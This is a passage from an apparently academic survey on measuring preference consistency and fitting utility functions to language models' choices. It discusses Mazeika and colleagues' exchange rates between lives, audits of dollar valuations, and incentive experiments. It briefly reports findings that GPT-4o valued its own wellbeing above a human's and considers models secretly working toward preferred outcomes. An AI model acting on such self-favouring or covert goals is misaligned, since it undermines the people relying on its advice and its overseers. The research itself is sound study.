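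*Afriat's efficiency index* measures how much we must shrink the budgets to remove the cycles. If we count less than 80% of the shopper's €10 on day 2, she can no longer afford the day 1 basket and the contradiction disappears, so her index is 0.8. Varian's index allows a different fraction for each purchase and averages them, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains. Only her day 2 budget has to shrink, so her Varian index is 0.9, the average of 1 and 0.8.

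An index of 0.8 means only that, for some utility function, she could never have got a better basket while spending 20% less. Many papers would describe her as wasting 20% of her income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, uses these purchases, in different units, to argue against that reading. Her two baskets cost €20 in total, and buying each at the other day's prices would have cost €13, or 35% less.

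Echenique also compares two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice follows the first set in nine purchases out of ten, while Bob alternates between the two. Both have an efficiency index of 0.8, because the index doesn't depend on how often the conflict occurs. The Houtman–Maks index does distinguish them, with 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob.

The *money-pump index* is the amount a trader could extract from a cycle, as a share of what the person spent. For the first shopper, this is (€5 + €2)/€20, or 35%. In a three-purchase example from *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026), the cycles have indices of 25%, 12.5% and 20%, which average 19.2%. Computing the exact average is NP-hard, and even 25 purchases have more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten. Kader estimates the average from random samples of cycles, corrected for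 how often each length comes up. For 396 households in supermarket data, the estimates closely matched an earlier shortcut that used only cycles of up to four purchases.

Neither index is ideal as a score. Andrews points out that Afriat's index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if one basket costs exactly the budget from which another was chosen. The money-pump index is positive whenever GARP fails, but a tiny change in a purchase can make it jump.

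### What would a random chooser score?

Someone who tosses a coin to choose between each pair of three options will produce a consistent ranking three times in four. In the remaining case, the closest ranking still fits two of the three choices. On average, the closest ranking fits 92% of these random choices. For any number of options, either a given ranking or its reverse must fit at least half the choices. A consistency score therefore means little until we know what random choices would score on the same questions.

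Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, made this comparison for two experiments. In one, subjects divided money between themselves and someone else. In the other, they traded the size of a prize against the probability of winning it.

| | Random choosers who satisfied GARP | Their average efficiency | Subjects who satisfied GARP | Their average efficiency |
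|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing money | 25% | 0.88 | 91% | 0.998 |
| Gambles | 9% | 0.82 | 56% | 0.98 |

In the first experiment, we would expect someone choosing at random to have an efficiency of 0.88, so that is not a good score. If the budgets in an experiment never cross, every possible set of choices satisfies GARP, so a perfect score doesn't distinguish consistent preferences from random choice.

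Uniformly random choices aren't always the right baseline. If the budgets cross only where hardly anyone wants to choose, a test can catch most random choosers and still miss real inconsistencies. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also construct artificial subjects by drawing from the choices that real people made on each budget. In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) go further and make random behaviour the default hypothesis. They accept that someone approximately maximises utility only if they can reject that hypothesis.

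Easy tests are a problem for research on language models too. Andrews describes a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 had an average efficiency above 0.997 in four areas, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments. But the tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and Andrews suggests that richer tests could expose more violations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

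We also need to know how consistent people are. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), all 75 decisions about seven lotteries fitted one stable ranking for about 26% of 308 subjects. Some subjects violated transitivity, but none had a cycle of three strict preferences. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 69 of 76 participants had no cycles within any group of questions, but only 26 kept the same order from one group to the next. Testing a single group of questions would have missed most of the inconsistency.

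### Separating a utility from a cycle

If people state how much they prefer one option to another, we can also check whether the amounts add up. Jiang and colleagues do this with the *Hodge decomposition*, which splits the stated amounts into a part that some utility function could produce and a cyclic remainder.

Suppose a respondent prefers A to B by 3, B to C by 2, and A to C by 2. These preferences form a ranking, so the respondent would get a perfect score for consistent choices. But A should beat C by 5, the sum of the first two margins.

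1. We add the differences around the loop from A to B to C and back to A. The last one counts as −2, because it runs from C to A. The total, called the *curl*, is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3. For a utility function it would be 0.
2. We need corrections that add up to 3. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal, so each is 1.
3. We subtract 1 from each difference around the loop.

| Comparison | Stated | Closest consistent | Cyclic remainder |
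|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C over A | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Sum of squares | 17 | 14 | 3 |

Utilities of 3 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C produce the consistent differences. The two parts are at right angles (2 × 1 + 1 × 1 − 3 × 1 = 0), so by Pythagoras's theorem their squared lengths, 14 and 3, add up to the squared length of the total, 17. The cyclic remainder therefore accounts for 3/17, about 18%, of the squared total.

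With more options, this becomes a least-squares problem, which a computer can solve quickly. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the resulting ranking.

If the remainder comes mostly from triangles, the order of closely ranked options is doubtful, but the order of distant ones may be sound. In one of their examples, a group of gourmets may have no consistent ranking of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or of caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet almost all prefer the second group of foods to the first. When some pairs are missing, longer loops can also be inconsistent even though every triangle is consistent.

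Exchange rates have the same structure once we take logarithms. Suppose one A trades for three Bs, one B for two Cs, and one A for five Cs. Someone with five Cs can trade them for one A, the A for three Bs, and the three Bs for six Cs. A single set of prices for all three goods exists only if no such loop makes a profit.

### Do language models' dollar valuations add up?

In an audit published in August 2026, Ford and colleagues used a related method to test six language models. Each model received a short description of a user, such as one whose main priority was a low fare, and answered two kinds of question about flights, apartments or hotels:

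- **Item questions.** What is the most this user would pay for the item?
- **Pair questions.** Given two offers with prices, how much would the second price have to change for the user to like both equally?

Suppose a model answers that a user would pay up to $400 for a fast flight and $300 for a slow one. If the flights cost $350 and $280, the fast one is worth $50 more than its price to the user, and the slow one $20 more. The model should then answer that the fast flight's price could rise by $30 before the user liked both options equally.

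The 300 questions fell into nine groups, one for each of three user descriptions in each of the three areas. Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times in separate sessions, for 4,500 answers per model. Within each group, they assigned each item its own dollar value, regardless of its features, and chose the values that best fit the average answers.

Even a model with a perfect utility function would show some error, because 15 answers to one question rarely average out exactly. Repeating the questions reduces this *sampling noise* but not *persistent disagreement*, the error that would remain if we knew each question's true average. If answers to every question have the same standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of the best fit is

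(1 − r/Q) × σ²/n + the average squared persistent disagreement,

where Q is the number of questions, r the number of values the fit can adjust independently, and n the number of answers per question. Each flight group had 38 questions and 19 adjustable values. With a standard deviation of $30, noise alone would produce an error of about $5.50. Asking each question 60 times would halve that, but a persistent disagreement of $10 would stay at $10.

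Ford and colleagues tested whether noise could explain the error by simulating 2,000 sets of answers that followed the fitted utility, with noise like that in the real answers. They refitted the values to each simulated set and compared the resulting errors with the real one. After correcting for nine tests per model, they rejected a single utility in all nine groups for five models and in four of the nine for Qwen.

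They also ran two local tests. The first compared the direct answer about two offers with the sum of two answers that link them through a third offer. The second compared the answer about a pair with the difference between the answers about its two items. The table gives errors as percentages of the average offer price. Its last three columns show how often the two estimates in a local test differed significantly or favoured opposite offers.

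| Model | Error: flights | Error: apartments | Error: hotels | Differed by path | Differed by question type | Opposite choice by question type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
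| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Qwen's better test results are weak evidence that it is more consistent. Its error was the largest of the six for both flights and hotels, but its answers varied so much that noise could explain more of that error. Its 6.2% by path is six of 96 comparisons, about one more than chance alone would produce.

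The design partly explains the hotel errors. Each hotel group had 23 questions and only three adjustable values, so the fit had much less freedom than it did for flights.

A more serious limitation is that the audit assumes utility is linear in money, so an extra dollar always matters equally. Someone on a tight budget may have a valid utility function that violates this assumption, and a model that described her accurately would fail the test. The results are therefore evidence against each item having one fixed dollar value, not against every possible utility function. The assumption is least convincing for the hotels, which cost from $100 to $1,000 a night and produced the largest errors.

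Ford and colleagues also didn't collect answers from people. The amount people say they would pay depends on the wording of the question too, so we can't tell whether the models are less consistent than the users they stand in for.

### Which conclusions survive the error

Whether an error matters depends on what we want to conclude. In the triangle, we can estimate each difference directly or through the third option.

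| Difference | Direct | Through the third option | Closest consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| A over C | 2 | 5 | 3 |

A is at least as good as the others by every estimate, so we can safely recommend it. But the order of B and C depends on which estimate we use. Bouacida and Martin (2019) similarly found in laboratory and field data that, despite inconsistencies, most people's choices left little ambiguity about which option to select from each set.

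The audit's reversals fit this pattern. Across the six models, the two question types favoured opposite offers in 12 of 108 flight comparisons, 6 of 108 apartment comparisons and 1 of 72 hotel comparisons. The hotel errors were much larger but rarely reversed a choice, probably because the hotel offers were far apart, with ratings from half a star to five stars. An error changes the choice only if it is larger than the gap between the options. These counts leave out reversals that noise could explain, so the true numbers may be higher.

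Exchange rates are more sensitive to error. Suppose a model values one hotel upgrade at $300 and another at $150, and each figure could be off by up to $100. Both upgrades are still worth something, but the first could be worth anywhere from 0.8 times as much as the second ($200 against $250) to eight times as much ($400 against $50).

Errors can also build up when many small differences are added. If each of 16 steps has an independent random error of about $2, the errors partly cancel and the total is off by about $8, but if the model overstates every step by $2, the total is off by $32. Ford and colleagues split four changes, two in apartment size and two in flight time, into smaller and smaller steps. For GPT-OSS, the average gap between the direct answer and the sum of the steps grew from 8.3% of the price with two steps to 36.2% with 16. All six models had larger gaps with eight or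 16 steps than with two, though four changes are too few to establish a general rule.

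## Utility functions fitted to language models' choices

Ford and colleagues asked language models for amounts of money and checked whether the amounts added up. Most research on what models value instead asks only which of two outcomes a model prefers, then estimates the amounts with a statistical fit. Later studies have largely adopted the method Mazeika and colleagues used in 2025.

### From 500 outcomes to a utility function

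They started with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, which range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Each question showed a model two of these, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They put 23 models, all released by the end of 2024, through the same procedure:

1. Pick 500 pairs at random, so that each outcome appears in two of them.
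2. Ask about each pair ten times in each order, and record the share of the 20 answers that favours each outcome.
3. Fit a Thurstone model, in which every outcome has its own mean utility and its own standard deviation.
4. Pick up to 500 more pairs, mostly ones whose fitted means are close together and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far. Ask about them, refit the model and repeat.
5. Stop after about 2N log₂ N pairs, where N is the number of outcomes, and use the fitted utilities to predict the choices in other pairs drawn at random.

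For 500 outcomes, this comes to 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the 124,750 possible pairs. The table compares GPT-4o with a program that answers at random.

| | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in new pairs that the utilities predict | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average share of answers for the favoured outcome | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Sampled sets of three outcomes that form a cycle | 2.5% | 33% |

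The random program scores above 50% in the second row because 20 coin tosses usually don't split ten to ten. The cycle rates are converted from logarithms, assuming base 10, as in the paper's plot. Mazeika and colleagues report a cycle rate below 1% for the largest models, which is lower than their figure for GPT-4o. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, tended to have higher accuracy and fewer cycles.

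Random answers can't produce an accuracy of 92%, so GPT-4o's choices clearly have a lot of order. But most random pairs are easy to predict because the two outcomes are far apart in the ranking, on average about 167 places in a list of 500. If the fitted ranking were always right about outcomes more than 42 places apart and right only half the time about closer ones, it would still predict 92% of the choices.

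### What each step assumes

| Step | What it assumes | How the study checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only "A" or "B" | The model has a ranking of every pair | Measures how decisive the answers are |
| Average over both orders | Always picking the same letter means indifference | Compares the fit with and without averaging |
| Give every outcome a real number | No outcome has infinite priority over another | Can't, with finite data |
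| Fit normal distributions | Choice rates reveal differences in utility | Predicts the more frequent choice in new pairs |
| Compare lotteries to their prizes | A lottery is worth the average of its prizes | Measures the error |

The question format imposes completeness, because a model can't decline to answer. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a proxy for completeness and find that larger models are more decisive. But a respondent can have either property without the other. One with a complete ranking that includes many ties would look indecisive, and one that follows an arbitrary rule, such as preferring the longer description, would look very decisive.

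When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "always pick A" is a learned way to express indifference. They also show that averaging the two orders, which counts such answers as choosing each option 50% of the time, makes the fitted utilities more accurate for many models. This is good evidence that the answers reflect a preference as well as position bias, but weaker evidence for indifference, since a 50% rate has several other possible causes.

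The meaning of a difference between two utilities depends on the noise model. Each outcome has its own standard deviation, so the same difference can correspond to quite different choice rates. When a model gives the same answer all 20 times, the rate shows only that the difference is large compared with the noise, and its size has to be estimated from other pairs.

The accuracy score hardly tests this spacing, because it counts a prediction as correct whenever the more frequent choice has the higher fitted utility. In the lottery test, which does depend on the spacing, Mazeika and colleagues compared the fitted utility of each lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, with the average utility of its prizes. The average error was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.87. The fitting procedure does not guarantee this, so it suggests that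 in stronger models the spacing from choice rates is closer to the spacing from lotteries. But even odds are an easy case, because a model that ignored the stated probabilities and averaged the prizes would pass. For uncertain events without stated probabilities, such as the result of an election, the correlation was −0.68.

They also tested whether models value some outcomes as a means to others. In one of 20 scenarios, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't. The stronger models' utilities for working hard were closer to what these odds and the value of a promotion would imply. With unrealistic odds, where hard work made promotion less likely, the gap stayed large. So the utilities seem to reflect what models know about how the world works, and are less likely to be just reactions to pleasant or unpleasant words.

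### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed results concern the value of human lives. For each group of people, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

to the utilities of saving different numbers of them. An *exchange rate* is the number of people in one group whose rescue has the same utility as the rescue of one person in another. They estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. In a similar experiment with years of healthy life, it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They point out that the same model may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly.

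An exchange rate matches amounts of equal utility, like the nine-hour flight that balanced a €40 rise in the fare. The list of outcomes may not contain an exact match, so the study uses the curve to fill in the missing amounts. It leaves out groups whose utilities don't fit the curve well.

If two groups have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. With d = 0.5, a slope of 1 gives a rate of 1.6, but a slope of 0.2 gives a rate of 12. A high rate can come from a strong preference for one nationality or from a weak response to the number of people saved. Someone who ignored the number saved and even slightly preferred one nationality would have an infinite exchange rate.

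If the slopes differ, the rate depends on how many people are saved. Suppose the utility of saving N people is ln N for one country and 0.5 ln N + 1 for a second. Saving one person from the second country is then worth as much as saving 2.7 from the first, but saving 100 from the second is worth only as much as saving 27 from the first.

### The dispute over framing

The original question doesn't specify that saving one group means letting the other die. A critic reran the experiment with the published code and added this, so one option might read "600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die", and the other the reverse. The table gives the value of one life implied by GPT-4o's answers, relative to a life in the reference group.

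| Group | Reference group | Original wording | With the other group's deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerians | Japanese | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Americans | Japanese | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslims | Atheists | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christians | Atheists | 0.17 | 0.73 |

In the rerun, the exchange rate was 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life with the original wording and 1.7 with the new one, though the order of the groups stayed the same. The exchange rates should also have stayed the same if the model put a fixed value on each life and counted a death as exactly as bad as a rescue is good. In that case, the new wording would double the difference between the options without changing the point where they balance.

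The critic suspected that models treated the original question as being about which piece of news would be more welcome. News about a rescue also carries other information about the world. For example, news that an American has survived malaria might be worrying, because malaria is rare in the United States and the case could be a sign of an outbreak. A model could therefore prefer the same news from Nigeria without valuing Nigerian lives more.

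In reply, the paper's lead author agreed that the question was about news, relative to what the model already assumes, and said that a different wording describes different states of the world. He argued that the malaria example doesn't apply because the study asked about terminal illness, which kills people everywhere. He also agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said that the exchange rates came much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering.

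This reply defends the measurement but weakens the conclusion people would naturally draw from it. The experiment did not test what advice GPT-4o would give in a war or how it would compare two charities, although "GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life" sounds like a prediction about such cases. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that each model may assume a different starting point. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured, for instance, would assign little value to news of a cure.

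They did test many other changes in presentation. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, reworded the question, changed the option labels, and placed the questions after long software-engineering tasks. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

These correlations are compatible with unstable exchange rates. The fitted utilities run from about −3 to 3, so a shift of 0.4 would barely affect a correlation over hundreds of outcomes. But if the slope is 0.3, a shift of that size that narrowed the gap between two groups from 0.55 to 0.15 would lower the exchange rate from 6.3 to 1.6, a change as large as the one in the rerun. The evidence therefore supports a moderately stable order among the groups much better than it supports any particular exchange rate in lives.

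Another problem with the finding that GPT-4o is selfish is that "you" may not refer to an AI. In a smaller test by the same critic, GPT-4o mini valued years of healthy life for "you" much more than for "you (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)", and least for an AI assistant described in the third person. The model may have been answering as an imagined human reader.

### Probes and open-ended questions

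If the fitted utilities are more than a summary of answers to one kind of question, they should help to predict something else. Mazeika and colleagues first looked inside the models using *linear probes*, formulas that estimate a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's internal activations. They trained the probes to estimate an outcome's utility while the model read its description. In the smallest model, the probes predicted choices little better than chance, but in the largest models they did almost as well as the fitted utilities.

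So the information is present in the activations, but a model might not use it when choosing. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had models choose which of two tasks to complete, drawn from a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems, everyday requests and harmful requests. They then fitted utilities to the choices and trained a probe on 4,000 of the tasks to estimate those utilities. For new tasks, its estimates correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma 3 (27B) and 0.94 in Qwen 3.5 (122B).

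They then used the probe's weights to change Gemma's activations as it read the two tasks, adding the weights for one task and subtracting them for the other. Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to about 99% of the time, depending on the direction of the change. A random change of the same size had no effect. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, since it shows that something close to the fitted utility can cause choices.

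But this isn't evidence that Gemma has one fixed utility function. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character, the character's utilities correlated slightly negatively with the default assistant's (−0.15). The probe trained on the assistant still correlated positively with the character's utilities (0.24), and the same intervention still controlled the character's choices. Gemma seems to reuse part of one mechanism for different sets of preferences, so the utilities depend on the character and context as much as on the network. The probe also gives true statements higher scores than false ones, so it responds to more than preferences between tasks.

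Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum they would save from a fire, and separately fitted utilities to the possible answers. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, and smaller models did so less often. The rate for Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 36.6% to 30.0% after they retrained it to match the forced choices of a simulated citizens' assembly.

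The utilities therefore carry over, at least partly, from choosing a letter to writing an answer. A critic objected that such tests show only what models say they would do. The lead author replied that what language models say is effectively what they do. The critic answered that no painting was in danger and that the models could surely tell. The lead author's reply holds when a user acts on the answer, but the museum question is still about preferences, like the original questions. A stricter test would offer a preferred outcome while asking the model to do something else.

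### Preferred outcomes as incentives

In June 2026, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman published such a test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They used seven recent models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were either policies or rescues, and those rescued were people of various religions and nationalities or animals of various species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

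They then gave every model four kinds of writing task: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which of the two entries was better, without seeing the promised outcomes.

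The same method compared other pairs of prompts. Each of the 28 cells in the table combines one model with one task. A cell counts as an improvement if the better entry came from the expected prompt more often than chance can explain, after correcting for 28 tests.

| Prompt | Compared with | Win rate | Cells with a clear improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
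| Appeal to make a strong effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | – |

The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect is possible. But the appeal to effort had a much larger effect. For example, it made the incident reports about 66 words longer on average, while a highly ranked outcome added fewer than two words.

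Zhou and Ackerman also ruled out several simple explanations. A direct appeal improved the models' work, so they weren't already doing their best. Larger differences in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help. An offer to save 1,000 people produced no better essays than a competition with no prize.

The last row of the table, however, shows that a promised consequence can affect the quality of the work. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and they removed outright refusals before judging. Since they didn't place these causes on the same utility scale as the other outcomes, we can't tell whether extremely low utilities reduce effort or the models learned a specific response to harmful requests.

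The experiment tests one way a preference could affect behaviour. A professional translator may care deeply about which charity her client supports and still translate equally well for any of them. Developers also have good reason to train assistants not to work harder for causes the assistants favour. The result is therefore strong evidence that these utilities don't act as rewards for good writing, but weaker evidence that they don't influence behaviour at all.

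Some earlier evidence suggests that models' preferences have some influence on their behavior. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Katarina Slama and colleagues found in 2026 that models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on the models' task performance. Advice and refusals are themselves choices among options, whereas a preference can affect the quality of work only if the model connects its effort to the promised outcome.

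### Must a utility function motivate?

On one view, a utility function is only a summary of choices. The representation theorems support this view, because they prove that orderly preferences have a utility function, whatever causes those preferences. A chess player's moves might accurately fit a utility function that she has never thought about. We can call such a utility *as-if*, because the chooser behaves as if she were maximising it.

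On the other view, a utility is real only if it helps cause behaviour. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes motivation as the process that starts, guides and sustains goal-directed behaviour. It counts choosing between tasks as one sign of motivation, and also studies effort and performance. By this standard, Gilg and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence of a motivating utility over tasks, while Zhou and Ackerman's found no evidence of one over distant outcomes such as rescues.

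Mazeika and colleagues make an as-if claim in an appendix, where they call utilities a "coordinate system" for whatever values an agent holds. Elsewhere they make a causal claim, that utility maximisation shapes the outputs of AI systems. High accuracy on new pairs supports the as-if claim, but the causal claim needs evidence from interventions or from other kinds of behaviour.

The failed incentives still matter on the as-if view, because how hard to work is also a choice. If a model could raise the chance of a preferred outcome by writing a better essay, without any penalty, a utility function that summarised all its choices would predict a better essay. If the essay doesn't improve, either the model doesn't connect its effort to the outcome, or something else matters more to it, or the utilities summarise only its answers to questions about preferences. In the last case, the utilities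 are still accurate for those questions, but we can't use them to predict what the model will do elsewhere.

What we need to know about a model's utility function depends on what we want to predict. To predict that a model would secretly work towards an outcome, we would need evidence that the outcome motivates it. Zhou and Ackerman therefore have a point when they write that apparently misaligned preferences are "not necessarily a safety concern". But a hospital or a charity could ask a model directly which patients or projects should come first, and a consistent bias in its answers could do harm even if the model made no extra effort to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest.

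## Tests of whether one ordering lies behind a model's answers

A hospital that asks a language model which patients should come first needs answers that follow one ranking, however the hospital arranges the question. A fitted utility function can't guarantee this, because fitting it means assuming a single ranking and treating every departure from it as noise. In 2026, three research groups tested that assumption.

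### Seven steps from worse to better

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Elena Ajayi, Angelica Chowdhury and Seth Lazar tested this in *Incoherent Values?*, published in June 2026. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. Each outcome and its six versions formed a seven-step *ladder*. GPT-5.5 then checked the 146 ladders, and 100 passed.

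The slides for *Incoherent Values?* show a ladder about how a person feels for ten minutes:

1. a faint flicker of contentment
2. slight pleasantness
3. mild happiness
4. happiness
5. notably strong happiness
6. happiness that matches the best moments of their life
7. happiness more intense than any they have felt before

Ajayi and colleagues tested ten models, six of them both with and without reasoning. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. The models also compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death, making each comparison 20 times.

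As the steps on a ladder get better, a model should pick the ladder outcome over a given alternative at least as often as before. On average, only 59.5% of the curves tracking how often a model did so never fell. For example, when GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between the happiness and the alligator, it picked the ladder outcome less often at step 4 than at step 3, and less often at step 7 than at step 6.

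Such a fall is a preference cycle only if it crosses 50%, though Ajayi and colleagues describe these falls as cycles. A model that usually picks mild happiness over the alligator, the alligator over ordinary happiness, and ordinary happiness over mild happiness has a cycle. A fall from 90% to 80% violates only strong stochastic transitivity, and Mazeika and colleagues' model can produce one because it allows a different amount of noise for each outcome. The 59.5% figure doesn't separate falls of this kind from cycles.

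### Dips, noise and flat curves

The strict test also fails curves that dip only slightly. In one example from the paper, the rate climbs from 10% to 90% but dips from 50% to 48% on the way. The closest curve without a dip explains more than 99.9% of the variation in these rates. Across all the real curves, the closest such curve explains 93.2% of the variation on average.

That figure is too generous, however, because it is based on whichever curve fits better, rising or falling, so a model that ranked outcomes lower as they improved could get a perfect score. Two other results are better evidence that models respond to the improvements. A one-sided test found a significant rise in 77.2% of the curves, and the step number helped to predict choices not used in the fitting for 95.1% of the combinations of model and ladder. So most models follow the general direction of a ladder but often rank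 neighbouring steps in the wrong order.

Chance alone could produce falls like these. Suppose a model's true rate is 50% at two neighbouring steps, and we record 20 independent answers at each. The two counts would be equal about 12.5% of the time. Otherwise a rise and a fall are equally likely, so the count would fall about 44% of the time. If the true rate were 50% at all seven steps, only about two curves in a thousand would never fall.

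Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so a model nearly always repeats its answer to the same prompt. The 20 trials are therefore not independent draws and amount to little more than two answers, one for each order of the options. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the sampling noise, but it magnifies the effect of small changes in wording. If a new phrase lowers the probability of an answer from 51% to 49%, the recorded rate can drop from 100% to 0%. The paper describes a resampling check for noise but doesn't report its results.

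A flat curve passes the test because it never falls. It should pass when the alternative is much better or much worse than every step of the ladder, but a model whose choices didn't depend on the step at all would also pass. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score but also the smallest share of curves with a significant rise. The table covers the six models that ran in both modes.

| Model | Never fell, no reasoning | Never fell, reasoning | Significant rise, no reasoning | Significant rise, reasoning |
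|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the strict score of every model except GLM-4.5. It also reduced the share of significant rises in all six models, so part of the improvement may come from flatter curves. Andrews cites a separate 2026 study by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but fewer when models reasoned for longer.

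Model size affected scores less than reasoning did. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 (8B) scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. This conflicts with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models are more coherent. However, developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The overall average includes GLM-4.5 Base, which has had no training as an assistant and scored 10.1%. Without it, the average is 62.8%.

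Flaws in the ladders may cause some of the falls. Step 4 of the happiness ladder is the original short sentence, while the steps on either side have much longer descriptions. A model that favours detail could pick step 3 over the alligator more often than it picks step 4 over the alligator, without valuing mild happiness more. GPT-5.5 judged whether each step changed only the intended property. It clearly approved all the steps in only nine of the 146 ladders. Its judgement was inconclusive for 115 others, and Ajayi and colleagues kept those that passed the other checks.

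### Moral rankings that depend on the order of the options

In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026), Katelyn Wasson, Kiwon Song and colleagues read the probability of each answer directly from the models' output instead of sampling answers. They used one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, each violating one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A model might have to decide, for example, whether it is morally worse for a boy to throw rocks at cows or for a former US general to say he would never buy an American product.

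Wasson and colleagues compared seven principles in all 21 possible pairs. They wrote a version of every pair for each of six blocks, which ranged from the most severe violations to the mildest, and presented each version in both orders. With five models, this gave 60 sets of 21 probabilities. They tested whether each set fitted a single ranking, either weakly (the model chose the higher-ranked principle with a probability of at least 50% in every pair) or decisively (at least 90%), and whether it fitted a mixture of rankings.

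The last column of the table counts the blocks in which a model had the same ranking, or the same violations, in both orders.

| Model | Weak ordering (of 12) | Decisive ordering (of 12) | Mixture (of 12) | Same in both orders (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
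| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

Random choices would produce a ranking of seven principles in only about one of every 416 sets of answers, so the 36 weak orderings are not due to chance. But reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 cases, so it is doubtful that the rankings reflect moral views.

In the most severe block, for example, Grok ranked a man stopping his wife from leaving home as the worst offence in the original order, and a US ambassador joking abroad about the stupidity of Americans as the mildest. In the reversed order, it ranked the joke as the worst and the man's treatment of his wife as the mildest. Grok favoured the same answer number in both orders for 20 of the 21 pairs, so the two rankings are almost mirror images. Yet the reversed set is one of the eight decisive orderings.

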